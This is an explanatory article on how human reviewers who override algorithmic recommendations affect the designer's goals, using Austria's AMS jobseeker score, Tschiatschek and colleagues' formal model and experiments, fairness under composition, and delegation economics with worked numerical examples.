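# Human Override of Algorithmic Recommendations and Its Effect on the Designer's Goals

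## The designer, the algorithm and the reviewer

A human override happens when a computer program recommends what to do about a particular person, and someone with authority over the case reviews the recommendation and decides differently. Employment offices, courts, lenders and child welfare agencies have used or tried such systems. The program recommends a training course, a loan refusal or release before trial, and a caseworker, loan officer or judge accepts the recommendation or replaces it. Organisations usually keep a person in the process to catch the software's mistakes. But a person who can correct the algorithm can also undo what its owners wanted from it, so the results depend on that person's values, information and attention as well as on the software.

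A decision made with an algorithmic recommendation involves a designer, an algorithm and a reviewer. The designer is the person or body that sets the system's goals and chooses the algorithm, such as a legislature, an agency or a firm. The algorithm uses recorded facts about a case to make a prediction, then uses the prediction to recommend an action. The reviewer sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, call the designer the "strategic decision-maker" and the reviewer the "practical decision-maker". In a public employment service, for example, the designer is concerned with unemployment rates, while the reviewer deals with individual job seekers. There is usually more than one reviewer, and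 a national agency has hundreds, each with a district and a caseload.

### The Austrian jobseeker score

Austria came close to running a system like this nationwide. In 2016 its public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing a statistical model called the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem, or AMAS, to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The AMS planned to require its advisers to use the model from 1 January 2021. According to the country's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the model used ten recorded items: age group, gender, country group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, earlier career, the regional labour market and the length of the current case. It computed the probability that a person would be in work for a set number of days within a set period, then used that probability to place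 the person in a group with high, medium or low chances.

A person's group affected the support they could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the high group got help aimed at quick placement, and the medium group got intensive support from the full range of services. People in the low group could still get 90 to 95 percent of the support measures, but not the expensive specialist training. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that people with good prospects would probably find work anyway, and people with very poor prospects might not find it even with help, so the agency expected its support to make the most difference for those in the middle. AMAS produced a group, not an instruction, but the group was in effect a recommendation because it opened or closed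 certain kinds of support.

The latest ruling held that AMAS was lawful, but the system has been abandoned. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from the start of 2021, finding that no law authorised this sort of profiling and that AMAS made automated decisions of the kind restricted by Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. In 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that ruling aside and sent the case back. The judges held that the score would itself count as a decision if it largely determined a jobseeker's group, even if an adviser had the last word. They left open whether it did, because the lower court had not found out enough about how advisers were to use the score. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco read the 2023 judgment as classing AMAS as an automated decision, which goes further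 than the judges did.

The lower court ruled in the agency's favour again on 1 September 2025. PPC Land quotes the court's finding that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computed value. The court's reasons, as PPC Land reports them, concern guidelines, training and controls, and do not include how often advisers in the pilot changed a score. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, which left the authority only an extraordinary one. The 2023 judgment still matters beyond this case. The Datenschutzbehörde (2026), which banned AMAS, cites it for the safeguards that a law permitting automated decisions must contain.

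The tool no longer exists, although Eurofound also describes the ruling as supporting its "continued use". VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in the autumn of 2020 and lost almost all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros. Johannes Kopf, the head of the agency, has said that it will not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations of that time. There is still an unusually full public account of what an adviser was meant to do with a score.

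### One case, from file to outcome

Suppose a 54-year-old woman registers at an AMS office in a rural district. Her case follows the steps Tschiatschek and colleagues describe for employment services in general, with details from the AMAS rules.

The office records her age group, her apprenticeship, her broken work history, her care duties and the weak labour market in her region. The algorithm uses only this information to estimate her probability of employment. If the probability is low, the algorithm puts her in the low group and in effect recommends ordinary support and no expensive course.

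At the review stage, the rules required an adviser to interview the woman before settling on any assessment. The adviser could look up an explanation of the classification and, if it seemed odd, ask a designated colleague in the regional office for a plausibility check. The adviser could also change the result, and the software could not change it back. If the woman disagreed with the adviser's own view of her chances, the adviser had to record the disagreement.

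Suppose she mentions in the interview that she has paid for half of a payroll qualification herself and badly wants to finish it. The adviser overrides the algorithm's recommendation by moving her to the medium group and booking the rest of the course. Some months later, she may or may not have a job.

Her outcome depends on the support she received, her circumstances and whatever else changed in the meantime. She never received the support the algorithm recommended. If she finds work, the score may have underestimated her chances from the start, or it may have been right about her chances without the course, which then changed them. We cannot tell which from her case alone, because we cannot observe how she would have fared in the low group.

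### What the caseworker sees, and what the caseworker wants

The adviser in this story had private information, meaning facts about the case available to the reviewer but not to the algorithm. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof lists motivation, the capacity for self-help, addiction, debts and housing among the factors AMAS left out. AMAS recorded education at only three levels (compulsory schooling, apprenticeship, high school diploma), so a half-finished payroll qualification would not have changed the score.

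In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe the difference between an algorithm's prediction and a person's in notation that also applies to other settings. The algorithm's prediction is *f*(*X*), a function of the recorded facts *X*. The person's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for relevant facts that only the person observes and *ε* for noise, such as the person's tiredness or a striking but uninformative impression. The functions *f* and *g* also differ, since people and software combine even the same facts in different ways.

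*U* and *ε* are separate terms, but an adviser can find them very hard to tell apart in an interview. The woman's enthusiasm might be evidence that she will finish the course and find work, or it might just be a pleasant manner on a good day, and the adviser would experience both in much the same way. Tschiatschek and colleagues add that reviewers may use unrecorded facts deliberately or without noticing, and that using them without noticing leaves room for biases about race or gender.

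The adviser may also want something different from the agency. AMAS was built on a view about where money does the most good. An adviser might care more about whoever is worst off, or might find it hard to refuse a course to someone who asks for it in person. Such a difference between the designer's objective and the reviewer's is a value gap, and it need not involve anyone behaving badly. Austrian law requires the AMS to place people efficiently and be thrifty, but also to ensure that groups especially threatened by unemployment get suitable support. An adviser who books an expensive course for a low-group client and a manager who objects can therefore both cite the same statute.

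A reviewer who wants to serve the designer's goals still has to know what they are. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine a caseworker who can forecast perfectly how each person would do with further training. If the agency only wants as many people in work as possible, the caseworker can apply a cut-off on employment chances. But if the agency also wants to encourage certain parts of the population to improve their qualifications, the cut-off will be wrong in some cases, and better forecasting will not reveal which. And if the agency's goal concerns the balance between groups, and different offices serve different groups, no single caseworker can see whether the goal is being met.

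Economists would recognise this as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, but who has different aims or knowledge, to act as you would wish. Here the agency is the principal and the adviser is the agent. The agency needs the adviser because the adviser knows things it does not, but that same knowledge makes the adviser's choices hard to check. An override might reflect a fact from the interview or a private preference, and the two can look identical on file. An algorithm changes the relationship somewhat by giving the agency a standard answer for each case, which helps it notice departures, but it doesn't remove the problem. Forbidding overrides would suppress the adviser's useful knowledge along with the unwanted preferences, while permitting them without limit would leave the designer with no control over which goals the system serves, as Tschiatschek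 and colleagues show in a formal model. The agency is also an agent of the legislature that gave it its task, so "the designer's goals" may already differ from what the public or its representatives had in mind.

### Deciding every case, or standing by

All this assumes a reviewer who decides every case. Writers on the subject call this reviewer a human in the loop, because the process cannot finish without them. A human on the loop monitors a system that runs by itself and may step in.

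If a caseworker in the loop does nothing, the jobseeker gets no decision, but if a monitor does nothing, the recommendation takes effect. The record is therefore the same whether the monitor was satisfied with the recommendation or distracted. This makes a low override rate weaker evidence that people agree with the algorithm under monitoring, since nobody may have looked at most of the cases.

Real arrangements can drift from one to the other. AMAS's rules put advisers in the loop by requiring an interview. The data protection authority worried that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the computed value routinely, which would have made them monitors in practice, whatever the guidelines called them. As a control, AMS offices tracked how often advisers changed the scores, so that managers, who were on the loop, could intervene where an adviser seemed to be accepting everything.

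### Algorithm alone, person alone, person with algorithm

To judge whether any of this helps, studies draw comparisons among three arrangements. With the algorithm alone, the recommendation takes effect without review. With the person alone, someone decides without seeing a recommendation. With the person and the algorithm together, someone sees the recommendation and then makes the final decision, which is how AMAS was meant to run.

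A study's conclusion can depend on which two of these it compares. Comparing advisers who see the score with advisers who don't tests whether introducing AMAS improved decisions. To test whether letting advisers override the score improved decisions, a study would compare advisers who see it with the score applied automatically. Advisers with the score might do better than advisers without it but worse than the score alone, in which case the algorithm improved decisions but the overrides made them worse.

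Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly distinguish the accuracy of a tool used in courts from how it performs against judges and how it affects their decisions. A tool may predict reasonably well but no better than judges do, and even one that predicts better may not improve their decisions, perhaps because they routinely disregard its advice. One systematic review they cite covered six tools for decisions about release before trial. Without judges involved, the tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

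### What a "correct" decision might mean

Saying that one arrangement does better than another presupposes some idea of a correct decision, and the word has at least three meanings here.

The narrowest meaning is that the decision matches the measured outcome. The adviser treated the woman as employable and she found a job; the judge released a defendant who then came back to court. Researchers like this meaning because they can count matches, but the count can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a population in which fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend. A model that never predicts reoffending would be right more than 95 percent of the time but useless. The count also depends on where someone draws the line between high and low risk, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard as a normative choice, not an empirical one.

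A decision can also be correct because it serves the designer's objective, which is a different test from whether a forecast was accurate, even when the objective sounds like a prediction. The woman's low score, for example, might accurately forecast what happens without the course. If the course would greatly raise her chances, withholding it is still a mistake by the agency's own standard, since the agency wanted to spend where spending changes the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues treat the designer's objective as a main goal combined with weighted statistics about society, such as the change in unemployment among women. On that view, one often can't judge a single decision by itself, because whether it helped depends on what the other advisers did with their cases.

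Lastly, a decision can be morally right. Someone might think it unfair to deny the most expensive help to the people with the worst prospects, even if doing so is efficient. On this view, the adviser's override could be right even if the woman never finds work and the agency would have preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Tschiatschek and colleagues set this meaning aside. They use the designer's decisions to determine which values should be realised, and do not assume that those values hold for everyone. They therefore study departures from the designer's objective, whether or not those departures are morally wrong.

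They also challenge the common view that including a human reviewer is enough to ensure the "correct" and "ethical" working of a system. That view may be appealing partly because it doesn't distinguish between these standards. A reviewer can meet one and fail another, as often happens in court. A judge may accept a forecast that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend and still impose a prison sentence, because judges also weigh deterrence and retribution. The sentence looks like an error if it is scored against later offending, even though the judge was not making a prediction.

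## How much of the designer's goal survives when reviewers can override

Tschiatschek and colleagues write the designer's objective, a main goal plus weighted statistics about society, as a formula, which lets them compare results with and without overrides on a single scale. The designer has a set of algorithms to choose from and picks the one, *A*, with the highest value of

*F*(*A*) = *g*(*A*) + *w*₁*ρ*₁(*A*) + *w*₂*ρ*₂(*A*) + …

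Here *g* is the main goal, such as the share of jobseekers who find work, and each *ρ* is one of the statistics, such as the gap between men's and women's employment. A statistic's weight *w* is negative if the designer wants that statistic to be small.

Two people who agree on every forecast can still prefer different algorithms if they weight the goals differently. For example, an agency might be comparing two algorithms. With the first, 60 percent of jobseekers find work, but the rate is 10 points higher for men than for women. With the second, 58 percent find work and the gap is 2 points. If the agency gives the gap a weight of −0.5, the first algorithm scores 60 − 5 = 55 and the second 58 − 1 = 57, so the agency picks the second. With a weight of −0.1, the scores are 59 and 57.8, so the agency picks the first.

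Agencies seldom write such a formula down, as Tschiatschek and colleagues acknowledge, and a real objective might not be a simple sum. But the formula does expose a problem with how a designer would normally choose an algorithm. The designer would choose it for its *F*(*A*), the score if every recommendation took effect. Reviewers make the final decisions, though, partly using facts the algorithm never had, and those decisions determine what jobseekers receive. If *π* is the rule the final decisions follow, the score the designer gets is *F*(*π*). The difference between *F*(*A*) and *F*(*π*) is how much overrides lower or raise the designer's score.

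### Reviewers without a limit

Observation 1 of Tschiatschek and colleagues is the formal basis for saying that unlimited overrides leave the designer with no control. A reviewer who may change anything can follow any rule, so the range of possible results is the same whichever algorithm the designer picks. If an agency adjusted its algorithm's weights, advisers who ignored its recommendations would make the same decisions as before.

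The observation that the designer has "no control" means only that choosing an algorithm doesn't rule out any result. Reviewers won't necessarily use their freedom to override. Most agencies also hire, train and discipline the people who review their recommendations, and a recommendation may sway a reviewer who is free to ignore it. The designer's control therefore has to come from something other than the choice of software, either limits on reviewers or their own willingness to go along.

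### A limit on overrides, and the wrong algorithm

An override limit constrains reviewers by capping the share of recommendations they may change. Tschiatschek and colleagues call this cap *ε*. If *ε* is 5 percent, reviewers who handle 1,000 cases may change up to 50 of them. Even with such a limit, a designer who ignores the reviewers when choosing an algorithm can pick the wrong one by the designer's own standard (Observation 2).

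One example proves this. Suppose the agency's only goal is to train everyone who would not find work otherwise, so *F* is the share of people the system classifies correctly. Algorithm 1 classifies 800 of 1,000 jobseekers correctly, and algorithm 2 classifies 780 correctly. If the agency looks only at the algorithms, it will choose algorithm 1.

But the two algorithms make different mistakes. Algorithm 1 is wrong about people whose circumstances changed after the interview because a factory closed or a relative fell ill, which no adviser could have predicted. Algorithm 2 is wrong about some people for reasons that come up in an interview, such as a half-finished qualification. Advisers can spot 50 of those errors, which is as many as the limit lets them fix.

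| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 800 | 780 |
| Errors that advisers can fix | 0 | 50 |
| Right after review | 800 | 830 |

The agency has chosen the combination that scores 3 percentage points lower. The general proof works the same way. Take two algorithms with *F*(*A*₂) < *F*(*A*₁) < *F*(*A*₂) + *δ*, where *δ* is smaller than *ε*. If reviewers can use their whole allowance to fix errors of *A*₂ but can fix none of the errors of *A*₁, the final score with *A*₂ is *F*(*A*₂) + *ε* > *F*(*A*₂) + *δ* > *F*(*A*₁). In the example *ε* is 0.05, and setting *δ* to 0.03 gives 0.83 > 0.81 > 0.80.

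In this proof, the advisers want what the agency wants and use every override well. The agency goes wrong only because it judged the algorithms as if nobody would review them.

The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Its assumption is also stronger than it needs to be. If advisers could also fix 20 of algorithm 1's errors, they would reach 820, and algorithm 2 would still be the better choice. At 30 the two would tie, and beyond that the agency's original choice would be right. The agency therefore needs to know whether algorithm 2 has enough extra fixable errors to make up for its lower accuracy. The accuracy figures don't show this, so someone would have to look at which errors each algorithm makes and what an adviser could find out about them. Tschiatschek and colleagues expect that designers usually won't know how reviewers will behave, and suggest that they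 could choose the algorithm that does best with the worst reviewers.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, reached a similar conclusion from a different model. In it, a person sees a recommendation and the algorithm's confidence in it, then either accepts it or works out the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *β* points, and working out the case subtracts *λ* points for effort. Someone who is right with probability *a* when working alone should accept whenever the confidence is at least *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*). For a person who is always right, with *λ* at 0.5 and *β* at 1, the threshold is 0.75. Below it, the person discards the recommendation, so its accuracy doesn't affect the decision. An algorithm can therefore do worse on these cases without making the final decisions worse, and a designer might accept that in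 exchange for more cases where it is both confident and right.

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the most accurate algorithm was not always the best one to pair with a reviewer, but on real data the advantage of choosing a different one was small and hard to find. They trained some classifiers for accuracy and others for the combined score of person and algorithm. On artificial data built to show the effect, training a simple classifier for the combined score made it 16.5 points less accurate but raised that score from 0.593 to 0.654. They also tested two types of classifier on each of four real datasets, two on credit risk, one on reoffending and one on hospital deaths. In six of these eight tests, the new training raised the expected score, which gives credit according to the algorithm's confidence in the right answer. But when they counted actual right and wrong decisions, the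 score fell in all eight. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data did find better classifiers for reoffending and hospital deaths, with gains of less than 0.01. The reviewer in all these experiments was a formula that always chooses rationally and never gets a case wrong.

An override limit also caps the harm reviewers can do, at least when the designer only cares about accuracy. With a 5 percent limit, even perverse advisers could not reduce algorithm 1's correct cases below 750 out of 1,000. But a limit gives much less protection to goals that concern small groups. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 jobseekers belong to a minority, and the algorithm recommends a course for half the minority and half of everyone else. If advisers cancel all 25 of the minority's courses, they change only 2.5 percent of recommendations. Accuracy falls by at most 2.5 points, but the minority's rate of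 support drops from 50 percent to zero. A designer who put a large weight on equal treatment could lose most of what they wanted at an override rate that looks negligible.

### Housing records in place of jobseekers

Tschiatschek and colleagues then tried out the model on data, using classifiers with different weights, or random draws, in place of human reviewers. The results can therefore show what could happen under the model, but not how much of it happens in an employment office. Measuring that would require records of real decisions by judges and caseworkers. In their workshop abstract, they say only that they "illustrate" the effect of reviewers' decisions on a benchmark dataset.

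The dataset contains 506 housing records from the Boston area and was first used in a 1978 study of what households would pay for clean air. Each record describes a census tract, not a person or a house (Guo, 2025, *Boston Housing and fairness assessment*). The classifier is given 13 features and predicts whether the typical home in a tract is worth more or less than the median across all tracts. "More" represents getting the training course. Two of the features, "proportion of blacks" and the property tax rate, represent characteristics such as gender or origin that should not affect who gets the course.

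Tschiatschek and colleagues chose their data for practical reasons. They wanted results that others could easily reproduce, and most public employment datasets contain no information on individuals. They found one that does, on the employability of students in the Philippines, but did not find out how its compilers had assigned the labels.

Still, the housing data are a poor stand-in, and one of the two sensitive columns has a misleading name. *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, a guide from Fairlearn, an open-source project on fairness in machine learning, gives the formula for the "proportion of blacks" column as 1000(*Bk* − 0.63)², where *Bk* is the proportion of Black residents in the town. A town where 30 percent of residents are Black gets the same value, 108.9, as one where 96 percent are, so a classifier that balances this column does not necessarily balance anything between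 Black and white residents. Fairlearn strongly discourages using the data as a benchmark, and the software library scikit-learn, which once supplied them, has removed them.

The classifier is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Tschiatschek and colleagues adjusted it to favour demographic parity, the condition that groups receive a favourable decision at equal rates. The training procedure rewards a good fit to the recorded labels and subtracts a penalty for each sensitive attribute, multiplied by its weight. The penalty is

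*ρ* = | average of (*x* − *x̄*) · *d* |

where *x* is the attribute's value for a record, *x̄* is its average over all records, and *d* is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise. It is zero when the records that get a favourable decision have the same average value as the records overall. For a yes-or-no attribute like gender, it equals the gap between the two groups' rates multiplied by each group's share of the population. With equal numbers of men and women and a gap of 20 points, *ρ* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

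Parity of this kind usually lowers accuracy. The guide to Scikit-Lego, the software that Tschiatschek's team built on, shows a classifier becoming less accurate on the same housing data as it becomes fairer by the guide's measure.

### Different values, nearly the same decisions

The first experiment measures how value gaps affect decisions. The designer puts a weight of 0.5 on the first sensitive attribute and 0.25 on the second. Tschiatschek and colleagues trained other classifiers with different weights and counted how many of their decisions differed from the designer's. A wide range of weights changed only 1 percent of decisions, or about five of the 506 records.

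A reviewer who holds any of those other weightings and is allowed to change just five decisions could therefore replace the designer's preferred results with their own. Tschiatschek and colleagues describe this as blurring the designer's values and transferring power from the designer to the reviewer.

The same result also supports a less worrying reading. If people with quite different weights would agree on 99 percent of cases, their disagreement hardly affects who gets what, and the designer has lost control of only five of the 506 census tracts. Those five decisions could matter a great deal if they all fell on one small group, like the 25 cancelled courses above, but a count of changed decisions doesn't show whether they did. The experiment is better evidence that decisions are a poor guide to values, since a manager who went through all 506 could not work out which of many weightings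 a reviewer had applied. This counts against the team's own suggestion that designers might infer reviewers' values from their decisions.

### Corrections that undo the designer's work

In the second experiment, the reviewers have no agenda of their own. They change any recommendation that conflicts with the recorded label to match it. An experienced adviser might do much the same by going with what has usually happened to similar people. Tschiatschek and colleagues made these corrections at random, in growing numbers, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The fairness statistics got worse with more corrections, which they attribute to bias in the data.

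This average drift is almost inevitable. The designer's classifier departs from the labels partly on purpose, because the designer trained it to give up some accuracy to get closer to parity, and each correction undoes a little of that progress toward parity.

In a hypothetical employment agency's records, 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women found work after a course. The agency wants to offer the course equally, so its algorithm recommends it for 50 percent of each group. Advisers then correct cases where the recommendation and the record disagree, and each correction makes the system more accurate. If they correct a random half of these cases, the recommendation rates will on average be 55 percent for men and 45 percent for women. If they correct all of them, the original 20-point gap returns.

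Of the three experiments, this one probably generalizes best, because the drift doesn't depend on anything specific to Boston. It requires only a designer who wants more equality than the historical record shows and reviewers who trust that record. If the designer only wanted to match the record, the same corrections would be a pure gain.

Individual runs with the same number of corrections could also produce quite different values of a fairness statistic, depending on which cases the random draw had picked. Two offices with identical override rates, both staffed by sincere and well-informed advisers, could therefore affect the agency's goals quite differently. An agency that monitors only how often advisers override would miss this difference.

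### Fair in each office, unfair overall

Reviewers who share the designer's values and know exactly what those values are can still collectively miss a goal that concerns the whole population, because each reviewer sees only part of that population.

For example, an agency with two offices might want to support men and women at equal rates. Office North has 80 male and 20 female clients and supports half of each group. Office South has 20 male and 80 female clients and supports a fifth of each group. Either manager could check the local files and find demographic parity, but the agency as a whole supports 44% of men and 26% of women.

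| | Men supported | Women supported |
|---|---|---|
| Office North | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Office South | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both offices | 44 of 100 (44%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Across the agency, men are much more likely than women to get support, because most of the men are registered at North, the more generous office. North has 80 percent of the men but only 20 percent of the women, a difference of 60 points, and its rate of support is 30 points higher than South's. The gap between men and women is the product of these two differences, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18 points. If the offices had the same mix of clients or the same rate of support, there would be no gap.

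Overrides can produce this result even when the algorithm's recommendations are fair and advisers treat men and women alike. In this example, the algorithm recommends support for 35 percent of men and 35 percent of women in both offices. North has good training providers nearby, so its advisers add 15 people, 12 men and 3 women, in proportion to their clients. South has few, so its advisers remove 15 people, 3 men and 12 women. Each office has changed 15 percent of its recommendations, which produces the table above. A limit of 5 percent in each office would have cut the gap to 6 points, with 38 percent of men and 32 percent of women supported.

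The offices also could not close the gap by taking more care over equality in their own files, because each office already treats men and women equally. With 50 places in North and 20 in South, equal treatment across the agency means 35 places for men and 35 for women. North would then have to support at least 15 of its 20 women and at most 35 of its 80 men, which would look like blatant favouritism to anyone auditing that office. The alternative is to move 15 places from North to South and support 35 percent of everybody. An adviser has no authority to move places and may not know that the move is needed.

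The difficulty isn't limited to public services. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair in isolation. One of their cases is online advertising, where an employer and a grocery service compete to show a person an advert. Suppose, for illustration, that two people are equally qualified for a job and the employer bids for each of them half the time. The grocery service bids 80 percent of the time for the first person, who buys a lot of groceries online, and 20 percent of the time for the second, who doesn't. Each firm has a fair reason for its own bids, but the grocery service wins whenever both bid, so the first person sees the job advert 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of the time and the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent.

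Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts that look unfair can combine into a fair system, as the lopsided numbers in North would. They conclude that you can't safely judge whether a system is fair by testing its parts separately, without understanding the whole system.

According to Tschiatschek and colleagues, if each reviewer makes the best decisions for their own local population, the combined decisions may not be the best overall. The whole population is a mixture of the local ones, and a statistic such as the gap between men and women depends on that mixture. Reviewers would need some form of coordination, such as running figures on their colleagues' decisions.

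Their third experiment tests for this effect in the housing data. They divided the tracts into two subpopulations, trained on 80 percent of the records and tested three strategies on the rest. In the first, a single classifier applies the designer's objective to both subpopulations. In the second, local reviewers correct some of the decisions towards the recorded labels. In the third, each local reviewer applies the designer's objective to their own subpopulation. Lower penalties are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

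| Strategy | Penalty, "proportion of blacks" | Penalty, property tax | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective, applied to everyone | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Local corrections towards the labels | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Designer's objective, applied locally | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

Tschiatschek and colleagues take the table to show that local strategies can realise the designer's values less well, or strike a worse balance between those values and accuracy. The results are too weak to support that conclusion, because it is hard to say that reviewers have worsened a system that predicts no better than chance. The task splits the tracts at the median, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and the accuracies range from 0.45 to 0.55. The test set has only about 100 tracts, which on a single split would give each accuracy a standard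 error of roughly 5 percentage points (the table reports none).

Most differences in the penalties are also small relative to their standard errors. The largest gap between the central strategy and a local one is 1.34, on the first attribute, with a standard error of about 0.8 if the errors are independent. The only clear difference is between the two local strategies on that attribute.

The central strategy, which applies the designer's objective to everyone, has a higher total penalty than applying the same objective locally (4.18 versus 3.94, using the weights of 0.5 and 0.25 from the earlier experiments). The local version is also slightly more accurate. These differences are probably noise, but they go against the argument.

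The subpopulations are also a problem. The team split the tracts at a value of 50 in the "proportion of blacks" column. If they used the column as supplied, values below 50 belong to towns where between about 41 and 85 percent of residents are Black, and the other subpopulation combines towns with no Black residents and towns where nearly everyone is Black. The split would then not separate majority-Black towns from the rest, although it sounds as if it would. The case for coordination rests on the North and South arithmetic, which holds regardless of the housing data.

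## When letting a person override improves the expected result

A reviewer who overrides an algorithm can use facts that it lacked, or pursue aims that the designer doesn't share. Economists treat this trade-off as a problem of delegation, meaning how much freedom a principal should give an agent. Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980) is an early treatment. A simple model in this tradition uses the same units for the benefit of the reviewer's information and the harm from the difference in aims.

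Suppose an employment agency decides how many weeks of training each jobseeker gets. By the agency's own standard, the right number is *x* + *v*. An algorithm can calculate *x* from the jobseeker's file, but *v* depends on facts outside the file, such as a half-finished qualification. Across jobseekers, *v* averages zero and is independent of *x*. The algorithm recommends *x* weeks, so its error is *v*. If the loss from an error is its square, so that being two weeks out is four times as bad as being one week out, the algorithm's expected loss is the variance of *v*. Suppose this variance is 9, so recommendations are typically about three weeks out.

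An adviser who interviews jobseekers gets a reading of *v*, but the reading contains an error of its own, with a variance of 4.5. Say an interview suggests 4.5 extra weeks. An adviser who weighs this correctly won't add all of them, because an unusually high reading is probably high partly by mistake. If *v* and the error both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is the reading multiplied by

Var(*v*) / (Var(*v*) + Var(error)) = 9 / (9 + 4.5) = 2/3.

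*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same formula in a model of people who can decide for themselves or delegate to an AI. Under this formula, the adviser here should add three weeks. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of 9 × 4.5 / 13.5 = 3.

Suppose the adviser also thinks that everyone should get *b* weeks more than the agency thinks they should. This raises the expected loss from 3 to *b*² + 3. An adviser who shares this view but takes every reading at face value has an expected loss of *b*² + 4.5.

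| Value gap *b*, in weeks | Algorithm alone | Adviser, correct weighting | Adviser, face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 2.3 | 9 | 8.29 | 9.79 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 13.5 |

Overrides help as long as *b*² is smaller than the reduction in uncertainty. With correct weighting, the reduction is 6, so the agency can tolerate a gap of up to about 2.45 weeks. At face value, the reduction is 4.5 and the limit drops to about 2.12 weeks. At *b* = 2.3, overrides therefore help with correct weighting but hurt at face value, even if the two advisers have the same values and evidence.

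Small value gaps add little to the loss; a gap of half a week adds only 0.25. But the losses from opposite gaps don't cancel out. If half the advisers add 2.3 weeks and the other half subtract 2.3, the agency's total spending on training will look right, but each decision will still have an extra loss of 5.29.

An agency that worries about its advisers' values could keep the decision for itself and ask them only to report what they learned. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with delegation and finds that the principal, here the agency, does better by handing over the decision, provided the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An adviser who wants more training for everyone has a reason to exaggerate in a report, so the agency has to discount what it hears and some of the information is lost. The paper also finds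 that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which is a reason for caution about letting managers strike out advisers' overrides.

All of this requires the agency to know roughly how much its files leave out. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who knows the range of possible situations but not how likely each one is, and an agent who always wants to go higher. Without randomization, the principal essentially has to choose between full discretion and a fixed decision. A rule that permits departures at random does strictly better because it hedges between the two. However, an agency might struggle to explain to a jobseeker why chance determined whether her adviser had discretion.

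### Where average harm comes from

With no value gap and correct weighting, the adviser's expected loss cannot exceed the algorithm's. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers or on squaring the errors. A reviewer can always accept the recommendation, and one who shares the designer's goal and weighs the evidence correctly will depart from it only when the evidence favours another choice by the designer's own standard. Some of those departures will turn out badly, but they help on average.

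If overrides lower the average result in this model, the reviewer must have different values, misuse information, or respond to the recommendation in a distorted way.

An adviser with no value gap has to misuse information quite badly to do worse than the algorithm, whose expected loss is 9. If the adviser multiplies each reading by some weight *k*, the expected loss is 9(1 − *k*)² plus *k*² times the variance of the reading error. This stays below 9 as long as *k* is positive and less than twice the correct weight. In the example the correct weight is 2/3, so even an adviser who takes readings at face value (*k* = 1) improves on the algorithm. If interviews were less reliable, with an error variance of 12, the correct weight would be 3/7. Taking readings at face value would then give them more than twice the correct weight, and the loss would be 12, compared with about 5.1 for correct weighting.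 An adviser who gives the interview too little weight forgoes some of the benefit but does no worse than the algorithm. How well real reviewers read their cases has to be measured.

A reviewer can also have good values and good information but mishandle the recommendation. Suppose the recommended number of weeks has a variance of 36 across jobseekers, and an adviser who distrusts software moves only halfway from the average towards each recommendation. This adds 0.5² × 36 = 9 to the loss of 3, making the total loss 12, which is higher than with no review.

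Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, give an example from lending. An algorithm estimates that an applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying, but the loan manager, like many people, underweights high probabilities and decides as if it were 67 percent. The manager has no extra information to offset this distortion, so lending becomes too cautious for the firm. By contrast, an adviser who accepts every recommendation has an expected loss of exactly 9, the same as the algorithm's. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, therefore loses the benefit of a review in this model but doesn't make the result worse than the algorithm's.

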